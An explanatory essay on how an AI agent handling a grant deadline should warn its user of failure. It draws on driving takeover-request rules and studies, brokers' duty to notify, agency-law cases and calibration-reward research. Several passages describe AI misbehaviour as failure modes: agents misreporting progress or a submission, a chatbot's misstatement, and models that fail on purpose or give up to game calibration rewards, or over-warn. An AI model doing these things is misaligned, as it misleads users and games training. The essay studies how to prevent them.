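Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway while the person behind the wheel reads or watches a film. Engineers call these cars *conditionally automated* because the person has to take over when the car reaches a situation it can't handle. The car signals this with a *takeover request*. The request has the same purpose as an alarm from the grant agent, and researchers have timed people's responses to it in well over a hundred experiments.

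The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping systems. These systems can drive cars at up to 130 km/h on roads where pedestrians are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures, and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. The driver can do something else but must stay in the seat, belted and able to take over.

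### From the request to a standstill

Three kinds of event require the car to request a takeover:

- A planned event, such as the exit where the driver leaves the motorway. The request must come early enough that the car could still stop before the event if the driver never responded.
- An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The request must come as soon as the car detects it.
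- A failure that stops the system from meeting the rules. The request must again come at once.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, it carries out a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach. At 130 km/h, the quickest ordinary sequence looks like this:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off films and games on its built-in screens |
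| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts to brake |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill and switches the system off |

The latest point at which the car can request a takeover follows from the regulation's aim of braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds after the request. Braking then takes nine seconds and 36.1² / (2 × 4), or 163 metres. A car that holds its speed until it brakes must therefore request a takeover at least 524 metres before a planned exit. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

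A deadline is a planned event, so the same calculation applies to the grant. The administrator's five hours correspond to the braking distance. If the researcher has 24 hours to reply before the harness sends the draft to the administrator, the alarm must go out by noon on Thursday. An alarm after 80% of the agent's time, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, would go out at about 20:00, eight hours too late.

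The car also checks that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. It also requests one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

Later amendments don't seem to have changed these times. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a log of proposals, summarises four supplements to the 2023 text, and none mentions the timing of requests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the new framework also covers systems that need a person as a fallback. The car must verify that this person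 is ready before it transfers control, and must reach a safer state by itself if nobody responds.

### How long drivers take

In *“Take over!”* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested shorter warnings than the regulation allows. BMW employees sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visual task on a screen. The team told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it requested a takeover. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in their lane. The takeover request came at the same moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before impact. A comparison group drove the same road manually and got no warning.

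| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Mean acceleration (m/s²) | 6.81 | 5.67 | 2.89 | 1.78 |

Drivers given 7 seconds of warning first braked about a second later than those given 5, which left them about half of the extra time for the manoeuvre. Both automated groups had two to three times the acceleration of the manual drivers, meaning they braked or swerved more harshly. The difference between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant on this measure, but three drivers in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

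Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time to take over was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within the same study show what made a difference:

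- Drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer.
- Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer.
- Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they had to take over.
- Drivers who could anticipate the request were 0.54 seconds faster, though few studies tested this.
- A sound was 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual request, again in only a few studies.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that when drivers have time, they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their posture, so the first result does not necessarily mean that people waste a longer warning.

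Averages are a poor guide to how much warning to give, because the slowest responses cause the accidents. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe warning time for this reason. They also note that the averages left out drivers who never reacted. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) likewise advises designers to look at the range. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reports that drivers in the university's simulator tests took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The car in the first table would have stopped before the slowest driver took over.

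### Why people who rely on automation return slowly

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 paper *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* reviews research on *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system too little and so miss its failures or notice them late. Parasuraman and Manzey explain this mainly by attention. When people have several things to do, they shift their attention away from a system that rarely fails and toward the tasks that need them. This usually works well, which encourages them to check even less. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

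Someone who has stopped following a task also needs time to understand the situation before they can act sensibly. In Gold and colleagues' 5-second condition, the manual drivers reacted 1.23 seconds after the crash came into view, excluding one who reacted before then. They were faster than the drivers returning from automation, even though those drivers had a warning tone. The comparison includes only four manual drivers, but the accelerations also suggest that returning drivers need this time, since those with 7 seconds' notice manoeuvred more harshly than manual drivers with 5.

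A researcher who delegates the grant on Monday so they can teach all week is behaving as Parasuraman and Manzey describe. Asking the researcher to watch the agent more closely would defeat the purpose of delegating. The agent must instead allow for the researcher's absence by warning early enough for them to return to the grant and for the administrator to do their work.

Suppose the researcher has reserved the administrator, who succeeds 95% of the time if called by noon on Friday. The researcher reads a message and acts on it within 3 hours 70% of the time, and within 27 hours 98% of the time. An alarm at 9:00 on Friday then rescues about 67% of failures, and one at 9:00 on Thursday about 93%. When the agent has failed, the extra day is worth $5,320 on average. These response rates are invented, but they show why the alarm should not be timed to the researcher's average response. If the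 researcher usually replies in two hours, an alarm at 10:00 on Friday fails in any week when they are slower than usual.

The driving experiments also suggest that people will use up part of any extra notice. With days of notice, a researcher would probably spend some of the time on other work instead of careful checking. The alarm should therefore give a time by which the researcher needs to reply, as well as the deadline. A short summary of what is finished and what is missing might help the researcher take over faster. The evidence from cars is mixed. Requests that indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers faster, but Zhang and colleagues think such requests could still improve what drivers do next, which their analysis did not measure.

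### Showing doubt before the alarm

Regulation No. 157 requires a steady light while the system works normally and a different signal when it requests a takeover, but nothing in between. Two teams tested whether drivers do better if they can see the automation's uncertainty earlier.

In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use a simulated self-driving car in snow. For one group, seven bars on the instrument panel continuously showed how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster when they needed to than the group without the bars, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

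Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simpler display, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers did other tasks in a simulator, and the reliability of the automation varied. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had more time left to avoid a collision. They were also more aware of the situation and better understood that the system could fail. In critical situations they paid more attention to the road, which may explain the safer takeovers. Unlike the drivers in Helldin's study, they trusted the automation more than drivers without the display did.

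The two results on attention are compatible because a useful display lets people look away while things are going well and draws their attention back when trouble is likely. This is much more efficient than constant monitoring. *Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, found that people adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty, so a display can show more than just "fine" or "not fine".

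An agent should therefore ask for different things when it first has doubts and when it raises a final alarm. If the grant agent writes on Wednesday that the business office hasn't approved the budget, the researcher can call the office and tell the administrator that Thursday may be busy, without giving up on the agent. If it later writes, "I can't sign in, and the grants office needs to start by noon tomorrow," the researcher should have the grants office take over. The first message may also help the researcher respond faster to the second, just as drivers responded faster when they could anticipate a takeover request.

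This works only if the doubt appears when failure is more likely. Simulator studies can arrange that, for example by linking the display to the snow, but agents' confidence is a much weaker signal. The agent would do better to report conditions the harness can check, such as an expired session, a missing approval or a rejected file. Some failures will still come without warning. If the portal crashes on Friday afternoon after four days of good reports, the researcher may be paying less attention than if they had received no reports. The display's mistakes are more dangerous when it has encouraged people to look away, so the final alarm can't depend on an earlier warning.

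The researcher also has no instrument panel in view, and a status page would miss people who have stopped checking it. The closest equivalent is probably a message whenever the status changes, with a phone call for the final alarm. The call corresponds to the car's sound and vibration. Drivers respond more slowly to a silent icon, which is a reason not to rely on email.

### When nobody answers

Stopping a car is usually safer than letting it drive on without a driver. But a stationary car on a motorway is still in danger, so the regulation requires only the greatest reduction in risk achievable in the circumstances. When an AI agent is handling an application with a deadline, stopping is often the worst option, because the application stays unsubmitted.

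Saving a draft is a good first step because it preserves the work with little risk, but somebody still has to submit it. Requesting an extension can help if the funder is flexible and the agent has authority to ask. But an extension depends on the funder's reply, whereas the car can brake without anyone's permission. NIH's policy on late applications would probably not excuse a stalled agent, so requesting an extension there would not protect the researcher.

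A better default is to send the saved draft to the administrator if the researcher hasn't replied by a set time. Suppose the researcher fails to reply in time to 20% of alarms. If the agent fails 27% of the time, as in the computer-use benchmark, and the administrator succeeds 95% of the time, automatic handover saves 0.27 × 0.20 × 0.95 × $20,000, or about $1,026 per application. This assumes that the administrator is already reserved and that the harness detects every failure in time. If it detects only half, the saving is halved.

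The researcher has to authorise the handover on Monday, because the draft may contain salaries or unpublished results and the administrator needs permission to submit it. The researcher also has to authorise submitting the best complete version early and correcting it later. NIH accepts a corrected version up to the due date, but if a funder accepts only one submission, submitting early by default could make an error permanent.

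Under the car rules, the request continues until the driver takes control or the car begins to stop, so sending a signal doesn't by itself complete the handover. The grant agent should also keep trying, by message, by phone and then through a second contact, until someone confirms they have taken over. The car's system switches off after the stopping manoeuvre, and the driver can't turn it back on until the next engine start. The agent should similarly stop editing once the administrator starts, because it could otherwise overwrite their corrections or submit a second version.

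### A user who may be asleep

Takeover times measured in seconds don't transfer to a deadline. A driver has to look up, understand the traffic and move their hands, while the researcher may have to read six attachments and find out who can approve a budget. People also sleep, fly and spend whole days in meetings, which the driving experiments exclude by design. If the agent loses its login at 23:00 on Wednesday, the researcher can sleep and still have most of the 37 hours before the deadline at noon on Friday. If it happens at 23:00 on Thursday, only 13 hours remain, and eight hours of sleep followed by a five-hour flight at 7:00 would use them all.

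The car can detect within seconds that its driver is unavailable, and it won't start the automated system without an available driver. An agent has no such check and shouldn't track the researcher's movements to get one. On Monday, it can ask the researcher when they will be out of reach before noon on Friday and who should receive an alarm during those hours. The harness can then move a checkpoint from Friday morning to Thursday afternoon, before the researcher leaves for the airport.

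Drivers also already know how to drive, whereas the researcher may never have used the portal or spoken to the grants office. For the grant, the administrator should usually take over, and the researcher may only need to say yes. A practice run would still help, as it did for drivers in their second takeover. The agent could send a test alarm on Monday afternoon that asks the researcher to reply and the administrator to open the draft. If the message lands in a spam folder or the administrator lacks access, they have four days to fix the problem.

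## The duty of insurance brokers to report that they cannot obtain cover

A client who asks an insurance broker for cover is in much the same position as the grant researcher. The broker deals with the insurers while the client gets on with other work. If the broker cannot get cover and doesn't say so, the client may learn of the gap only after a fire or a fatal accident, when it is too late to buy cover. American courts have dealt with such cases for more than a century. They developed the rule that a broker who agrees to obtain insurance must use reasonable care to get it and must tell the client promptly if that fails.

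### Nine days in November

Bernadine Wiles ran a taxi company in North Carolina. Her broker, Ralph Mullinax, had arranged her insurance against injuries to employees every year since 1951 and repeatedly told her that she "had nothing to worry about". The policy ran out on 8 November 1958. Mullinax tried two other insurers, and both refused. The second refusal reached him on 20 November, but he didn't tell her. On 29 November one of her drivers died in an accident at work, and when she reported it, she learned that she had no cover. She became liable for $8,800 in compensation and spent $500 on a lawyer.

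A trial judge threw out her claim against Mullinax, but the Supreme Court of North Carolina revived it in *Wiles v. Mullinax* (1966). The court was willing to assume that Mullinax had tried hard enough to find insurance. In that case, he could have avoided liability simply by telling her in time that he couldn't get it.

A jury awarded Wiles the full $9,300. In *Wiles v. Mullinax* (1967), the same court ordered another trial because the jury should have heard an argument that she had cover all along. Mullinax had issued a temporary contract in the second insurer's name, and the insurer could not cancel it without giving her 30 days' notice. The UNC School of Government's *Failure to Procure Insurance*, a model instruction for North Carolina juries, still includes the duty to notify a customer when cover cannot be obtained. It explains that the customer needs a chance to buy insurance elsewhere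 or find other protection.

That reason also suggests that the broker must give notice while the client can still act on it, even if the broker hopes that a third insurer will accept. By the same reasoning, an agent locked out of the grant portal on Wednesday night should tell the user by Thursday morning, even if it expects to get back in.

### Which warnings counted

In *Offshore Production Contractors Inc v. Republic Underwriters Insurance Company* (1990), the client laid oil pipelines in the Gulf of Mexico and was worried about autumn storms. Its broker, Peter Barbara, suggested extra cover for the cost of idle crews and equipment. Two of Barbara's colleagues negotiated the policy and rejected wording that would have covered weather delays, but didn't tell him. Barbara told the client that the policy appeared to cover idle time "for whatever reason", though he added that no court had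 yet interpreted the clause. Storms then delayed a repair for about four weeks, and the insurer refused to pay.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $250,000 judgment against the brokerage, which could have avoided liability by promptly telling the client that the policy didn't cover bad weather. Barbara's caveat was true, but it gave the client no reason to look for another policy. His colleagues had the useful information and didn't pass it on. A grant agent could fail in the same way if the harness records a rejected password but doesn't pass that record to the model, and the model reports good progress.

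A specific warning can protect the broker even when it comes very late. In *Cosmos, Queens Ltd. v Matthias Saechang Im Agency* (2010), a New York store that sold jewellery had asked its broker, Im, to match its existing insurance. The new policy covered little or no theft of jewellery, and Im told the owner, Lee, only after the policy had renewed for a second year. Im then offered Lee an application for a specialist jewellers' policy and a letter requesting $200,000 of cover from the current insurer. Lee had the letter for at least a month and returned it just before 5 p.m. on the day of the robbery. The insurer paid $100,000, which was less than the loss.

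The court found that Im had broken the duty to notify, but it dismissed the claim because Lee's own delay had caused the shortfall. Lee said the specialist policy would have taken months to arrange. If so, the $200,000 option was the only realistic one, and a court that gave less weight to the two forms might have divided the loss.

An accurate warning can also fail to reach the person who needs it. *Craddock International Incorporated v. W.K.P. Wilson & Son, Inc* (1997) concerned a fish-meal plant worth $1.7 million that was to travel by sea from Venezuela to Peru. On 21 September 1989 the broker told the cargo owner's manager by fax that it could not yet confirm insurance. A shareholder supervising the loading in Venezuela thought a surveyor's inspection meant the plant was insured, and the ship left on the 24th. It sank the next day. The broker, which hadn't heard about the sinking, sent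 a quote on the 26th.

The trial judge rejected the claim that the broker had negligently delayed getting this insurance, but awarded $1 million over a mistake with a different policy. For the grant, the agent should tell both the administrator and the researcher that the application has not yet been submitted, because either might otherwise assume that it has.

### Facts, but rarely odds

The rule requires brokers only to tell clients that they don't have the insurance they asked for. None of these brokers had to estimate the chance of getting cover. In another Louisiana case, the Fifth Circuit restated the duty to notify promptly but held that the agents had no duty to explain the policy's terms.

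Anyone who acts for someone else (an agent, in legal terms) has a broader duty to keep that person (the principal) informed. Under section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties, unless this would breach a superior duty to someone else. An appeals court relied on an earlier version of this rule in *Muller v. Wise*. California's Civil Code has a shorter version, which requires "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed of the agent's acts.

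This duty applies whether or not the task fails. If a human assistant were submitting the grant application and the portal locked them out, the researcher would want to know, even if the assistant expected to solve the problem.

Lawyers have a duty that comes closer to forecasting. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.4. Communications*, a lawyer must keep the client reasonably informed, including about significant developments that affect timing. A lawyer who can't answer a question promptly should tell the client when to expect an answer. Lawyers may not withhold information for their own convenience. Under the official comments, a lawyer in litigation should also explain the "prospects of success", though not necessarily as a percentage.

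One practical reason for this restraint is that a court can find out whether Mullinax called Wiles after 20 November, but it can't tell from a single failure whether "a 10% chance of failure" was a bad forecast. That takes a record of many similar cases. A broker with an unusual client may not have such a record, but a company whose agent has submitted thousands of applications has one. A duty to disclose a fact such as "20 of the last 200 submissions to this portal failed" would be a fairly small extension of the existing duty. A duty to give the agent's own opinion of its chances would be a much larger extension, and the evidence on agents' forecasts doesn't justify it yet.

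### What a forecast would add to prompt notice

The grant figures give a rough value for each kind of information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent gets stuck on Thursday evening. If the researcher hears at once, an administrator whom nobody has reserved can rescue 30% of these failures, as assumed earlier, while one reserved on Monday can rescue 90%. If nobody reports the failure, the researcher learns of it after the deadline. The researcher's average costs are then:

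| | No notice of failure | Prompt notice of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast, no reservation | $2,000 | $1,460 |
| Forecast on Monday, administrator reserved | $2,600 | $800 |

Prompt notice alone saves $540, and adding a forecast saves another $660. A forecast without notice is worse here than having neither, because the researcher pays $600 for an administrator whom nobody calls. The courts were therefore right to impose the duty of prompt notice first.

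Reliable notice also makes a reservation slightly less necessary. If p is the chance of failure, waiting for news costs an average of p × ($600 + 0.7 × $20,000), or $14,600p, while reserving on Monday costs an average of $600 + $2,000p. Reserving is therefore cheaper than waiting for news when p is above 600/12,600, or 4.8%. It is cheaper than doing nothing when p is above 3.3%.

### Who is responsible when the agent is software

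An AI agent can't owe any of these duties. The American Law Institute's Restatement (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software doesn't agree to anything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under common law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents also can't pay damages or appear in court. Responsibility therefore has to fall on a company or a user, through agency law, product liability, contract or statute.

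In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for its chatbot's negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest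 and fees.

This small-claims decision doesn't bind American courts, but its reasoning would fit an agent that reports "submitted" when the application is still a draft. The company would have made a false statement, and the researcher would have relied on it by sending the administrator home. Damages would be harder to prove because nobody knows whether the funder would have chosen the researcher's proposal, whereas Moffatt could subtract one fare from another and Wiles could add up her payments.

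Older cases also distinguish between a job done badly and one never started. In *Pittsburgh Plate Glass Co. v. Blue Island Trust & Savings Bank* (1933), a company gave a bank a $1,000 claim to file in court against a dead customer's estate by February 1930. By the company's account, a bank official agreed to file it and told the company's messenger that everything was OK. The bank put the claim in a cabinet and left it there until after the deadline. An Illinois appeals court reversed the company's award because the bank had promised to file the claim for free and had never begun.

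Under that rule, the maker of a free chatbot would face less liability if the chatbot promised work and did nothing than if it started the work and did it badly. Courts have since become more willing to enforce promises that people reasonably relied on, and a subscriber, unlike a free user, has paid for the service. But the maker could still raise this argument against a free user who lost a month relying on the chatbot's promises.

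Scholars disagree about how much agency law can contribute. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers should use the legal duty of loyalty to help align AI agents. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its user, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents can't fulfil the duty of disclosure and that the threat of liability can't deter them. It also argues that there is no single agent and principal, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what AI agents do.

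For deadlines, the last of these problems seems the most serious. The threat of liability can lead a company to build a harness that checks the portal and telephones the researcher, even though it has no effect on the model itself. The model doesn't need to understand a duty for this to work. If the university runs its own harness on another firm's model, it is much less clear which of them should add these checks. The case is simpler when a professional uses an agent. If Mullinax had used one to approach insurers, he would presumably still have had to tell Wiles that they had refused.

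### European rules on accuracy and defective software

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate those systems are. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing eligibility for public benefits. An agent that fills in a researcher's own application would probably not count as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Even once the duties apply, one accuracy figure for a whole product may be of little use in predicting how it will perform on a particular portal.

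The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was negligent. The harm must be injury, property damage, or loss of data, and financial loss alone doesn't qualify. The Directive might therefore help a patient who fell ill because a defective agent failed to reorder their medicine, but it would not help the grant researcher.

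### Warnings that work as disclaimers

Business Law Today advises companies that use AI tools to warn consumers of any limitations, in light of Moffatt's case. Such warnings could also protect the companies. In the jewellery store case, a client who received a warning and did nothing had to bear the loss. A company could attach "this task may fail" to every job and then blame any user who hadn't arranged a fallback.

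A warning that is the same for a room booking and a $20,000 grant should not have that effect, because it gives the researcher no reason to call the administrator about the grant but not the booking. It resembles Barbara's remark that no court had interpreted the clause, whereas Im's warning named the gap and came with two forms to sign. A company might also exaggerate every risk to protect itself, but this would show in its records. If its agent forecasts a 40% chance of failure on jobs that fail 10% of the time, the warnings are badly calibrated, even though they are cautious.

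The objection is partly right. Even with a good warning, the researcher bears an average cost of $800, whereas they would bear none if the company compensated users for every failure. But few companies would offer that for the price of a subscription, and compensation paid the following year wouldn't get the application back into the round.

It would be fairer for the warning to shift only the risk it describes to the user. A warning on Monday of "a 10% chance of failure" lets the researcher prepare for a lost login, but not for an agent that loses its login on Wednesday and doesn't report it until Friday. Courts treat a broker's duty to take care and duty to give notice as separate, and a contract for an AI agent could do the same. The user would accept the stated risk of failure, and the company would pay if it didn't report a failure by an agreed time, such as 9:00 on Thursday.

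## Training and testing an agent's warnings

A contract can make a company pay when its agent reports a failure late, but the company still has to build an agent that gives good warnings. Agents often greatly overestimate their chance of success, probably partly because of how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.

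With that reward, a guess that has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward at all, so a model that guesses and claims to be 99% sure does as well as one that admits it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on confidence too. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

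a − (q − a)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score's squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99 if it is right and -0.81 if it is wrong.

Write s for the chance that the answer is correct, since p already stands for the chance of failure. The average reward is then

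s[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − s)q² = 2sq − q² = s² − (q − s)².

The last term is zero when q equals s and lowers the score otherwise, so the model gets its highest average score, s², by stating its true chance of success. Because s² rises with s, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that fails on purpose and correctly states 0% scores zero, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success scores on average.

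This result needs both parts of the reward. If developers rewarded only calibration, a model could earn a perfect score every time by failing on purpose and forecasting failure. Damani and colleagues also warn against replacing the squared gap with the logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest probabilities, because its penalties have no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would earn −0.19 on average, while deliberately failing and forecasting failure would earn 0. A model would do better to fail deliberately whenever its chance of success was below about 65%.

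### What the new reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Test and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
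|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, with calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six other question sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other question sets, with calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are for the models trained on HotpotQA. Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy, and confidence that had been no better than guessing began to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Merely telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence level reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

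On unfamiliar questions, though, the stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points, far too much for a researcher with a 3.3% threshold. The model also stated its confidence after answering, but Monday's forecast has to come before the work. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

An earlier approach judged a whole text by its effect on the reader. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions, and trains for this with scoring rules like the Brier score. By that standard, a grant agent would do badly if it put an honest "10% chance of failure" under three paragraphs of good news and the researcher then expected a 1% chance.

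### Training agents on longer tasks

In 2026 Hathidara extended the method to agents. At every step of a simulated household chore, a 7-billion-parameter model stated how likely it was to complete the chore. The model attempted each chore six times, and the final outcome of each attempt determined the score for every forecast made during it.

Training reduced the model's ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Because the model failed at most tasks, much of that improvement came from lowering its average confidence, which fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But the model also got better at identifying hard tasks early. At the first step, before any action had returned a result, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

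It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. In a second set of text games it did, but only in the first few steps. The method therefore looks more promising for Monday's forecast, which depends on how hard the application is, than for Wednesday's, which depends on how this attempt is going. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) addresses the attempt itself, using a separate predictor based on the agent's whole record instead of just its final output.

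The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model with and without tools on questions it got wrong either way. When the researchers trained it to search the web, its average confidence in those wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of questions. When they trained it to run code for mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 97% to 87% on one set. They suggest this is because code often produces an error message when something is wrong, while a search nearly always returns something. A grant agent may likewise become too confident after reading the funder's guidance, and more realistic after running the portal's validation check.

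### Tests that give no credit for doubt

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models and between training methods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing never lowers a model's score. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that recognises it is stuck and hands over its work gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

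Judging models only by accuracy can have a large effect on their rankings. The published version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on a test of factual questions, although o4-mini got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The paper also reports a test of a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

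"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the scoring in the question. A test can tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a confidence of exactly t, the expected gain and loss cancel out. For the grant, t would be 96.7%, because the researcher wants a warning whenever the risk is above 3.3%. The penalty for failing without a warning would then be 29 points, which matches the 29 false alarms the researcher could accept for each failure caught.

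An agent can warn the researcher and still attempt the task, unlike a model that declines a question. A benchmark could therefore also score agents' forecasts without lowering their pass rates.

Stating the penalty helps only if models respond to it, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. The models hardly ever abstained more as the penalty rose, even when their own stated confidence implied that they should. Losses fell sharply when the team applied the right abstention threshold to that confidence outside the model. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale where −1 is the worst score.

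*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that one model, Gemma 27B, abstained more when its confidence was lower or the instructed threshold was higher, but gave its confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have. For now, it is safer to have the agent supply a probability and the harness compare it with the researcher's threshold.

### Warning about everything

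If a company trains its agent on customer complaints, the agent could learn to predict trouble every time. Users would complain much more often about a failure the agent didn't warn them about than about an unnecessary warning. The puzzle training described earlier produced an extreme case, a model that called every task impossible.

The obvious remedy is to penalise excessive doubt as well, as Damani and colleagues' reward does. Under that reward, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.81 on average if it forecasts a 90% chance of success, but 0.65 if it forecasts 50%. Their results show that this works when models answer questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler remedy, a fixed reward for "I don't know". The size of the reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate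 rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. A developer would have to experiment to find the right size of reward for warnings.

Neither remedy does much about an agent that honestly reports its average chance of success for every task. Suppose half of all applications have a 1% risk of failure and half have a 19% risk. An agent that always forecasts a 90% chance of success scores 0.81 on average, while one that gives the correct forecast for each kind scores 0.818. Training would only slightly favor the second agent, although it is much more useful to the researcher.

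A developer could instead use a reward that counts errors more heavily when they fall near users' actual thresholds, such as risks between 1% and 20%. Hathidara compared six scoring formulas on a simulated shopping task and found no clear difference between them. However, the agent usually failed at the task, so the result is weak evidence about agents that usually succeed.

### Giving up after a low forecast

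When the agent forecasts before doing the work, the calibration reward also weakens its incentive to succeed after a low forecast. Once the agent has stated q, success earns 2q more points than failure. The difference is 1.8 points after a forecast of 90%, 0.2 after 10%, and nothing after zero. If training also penalizes time or tokens, an agent that has forecast failure may score higher by giving up.

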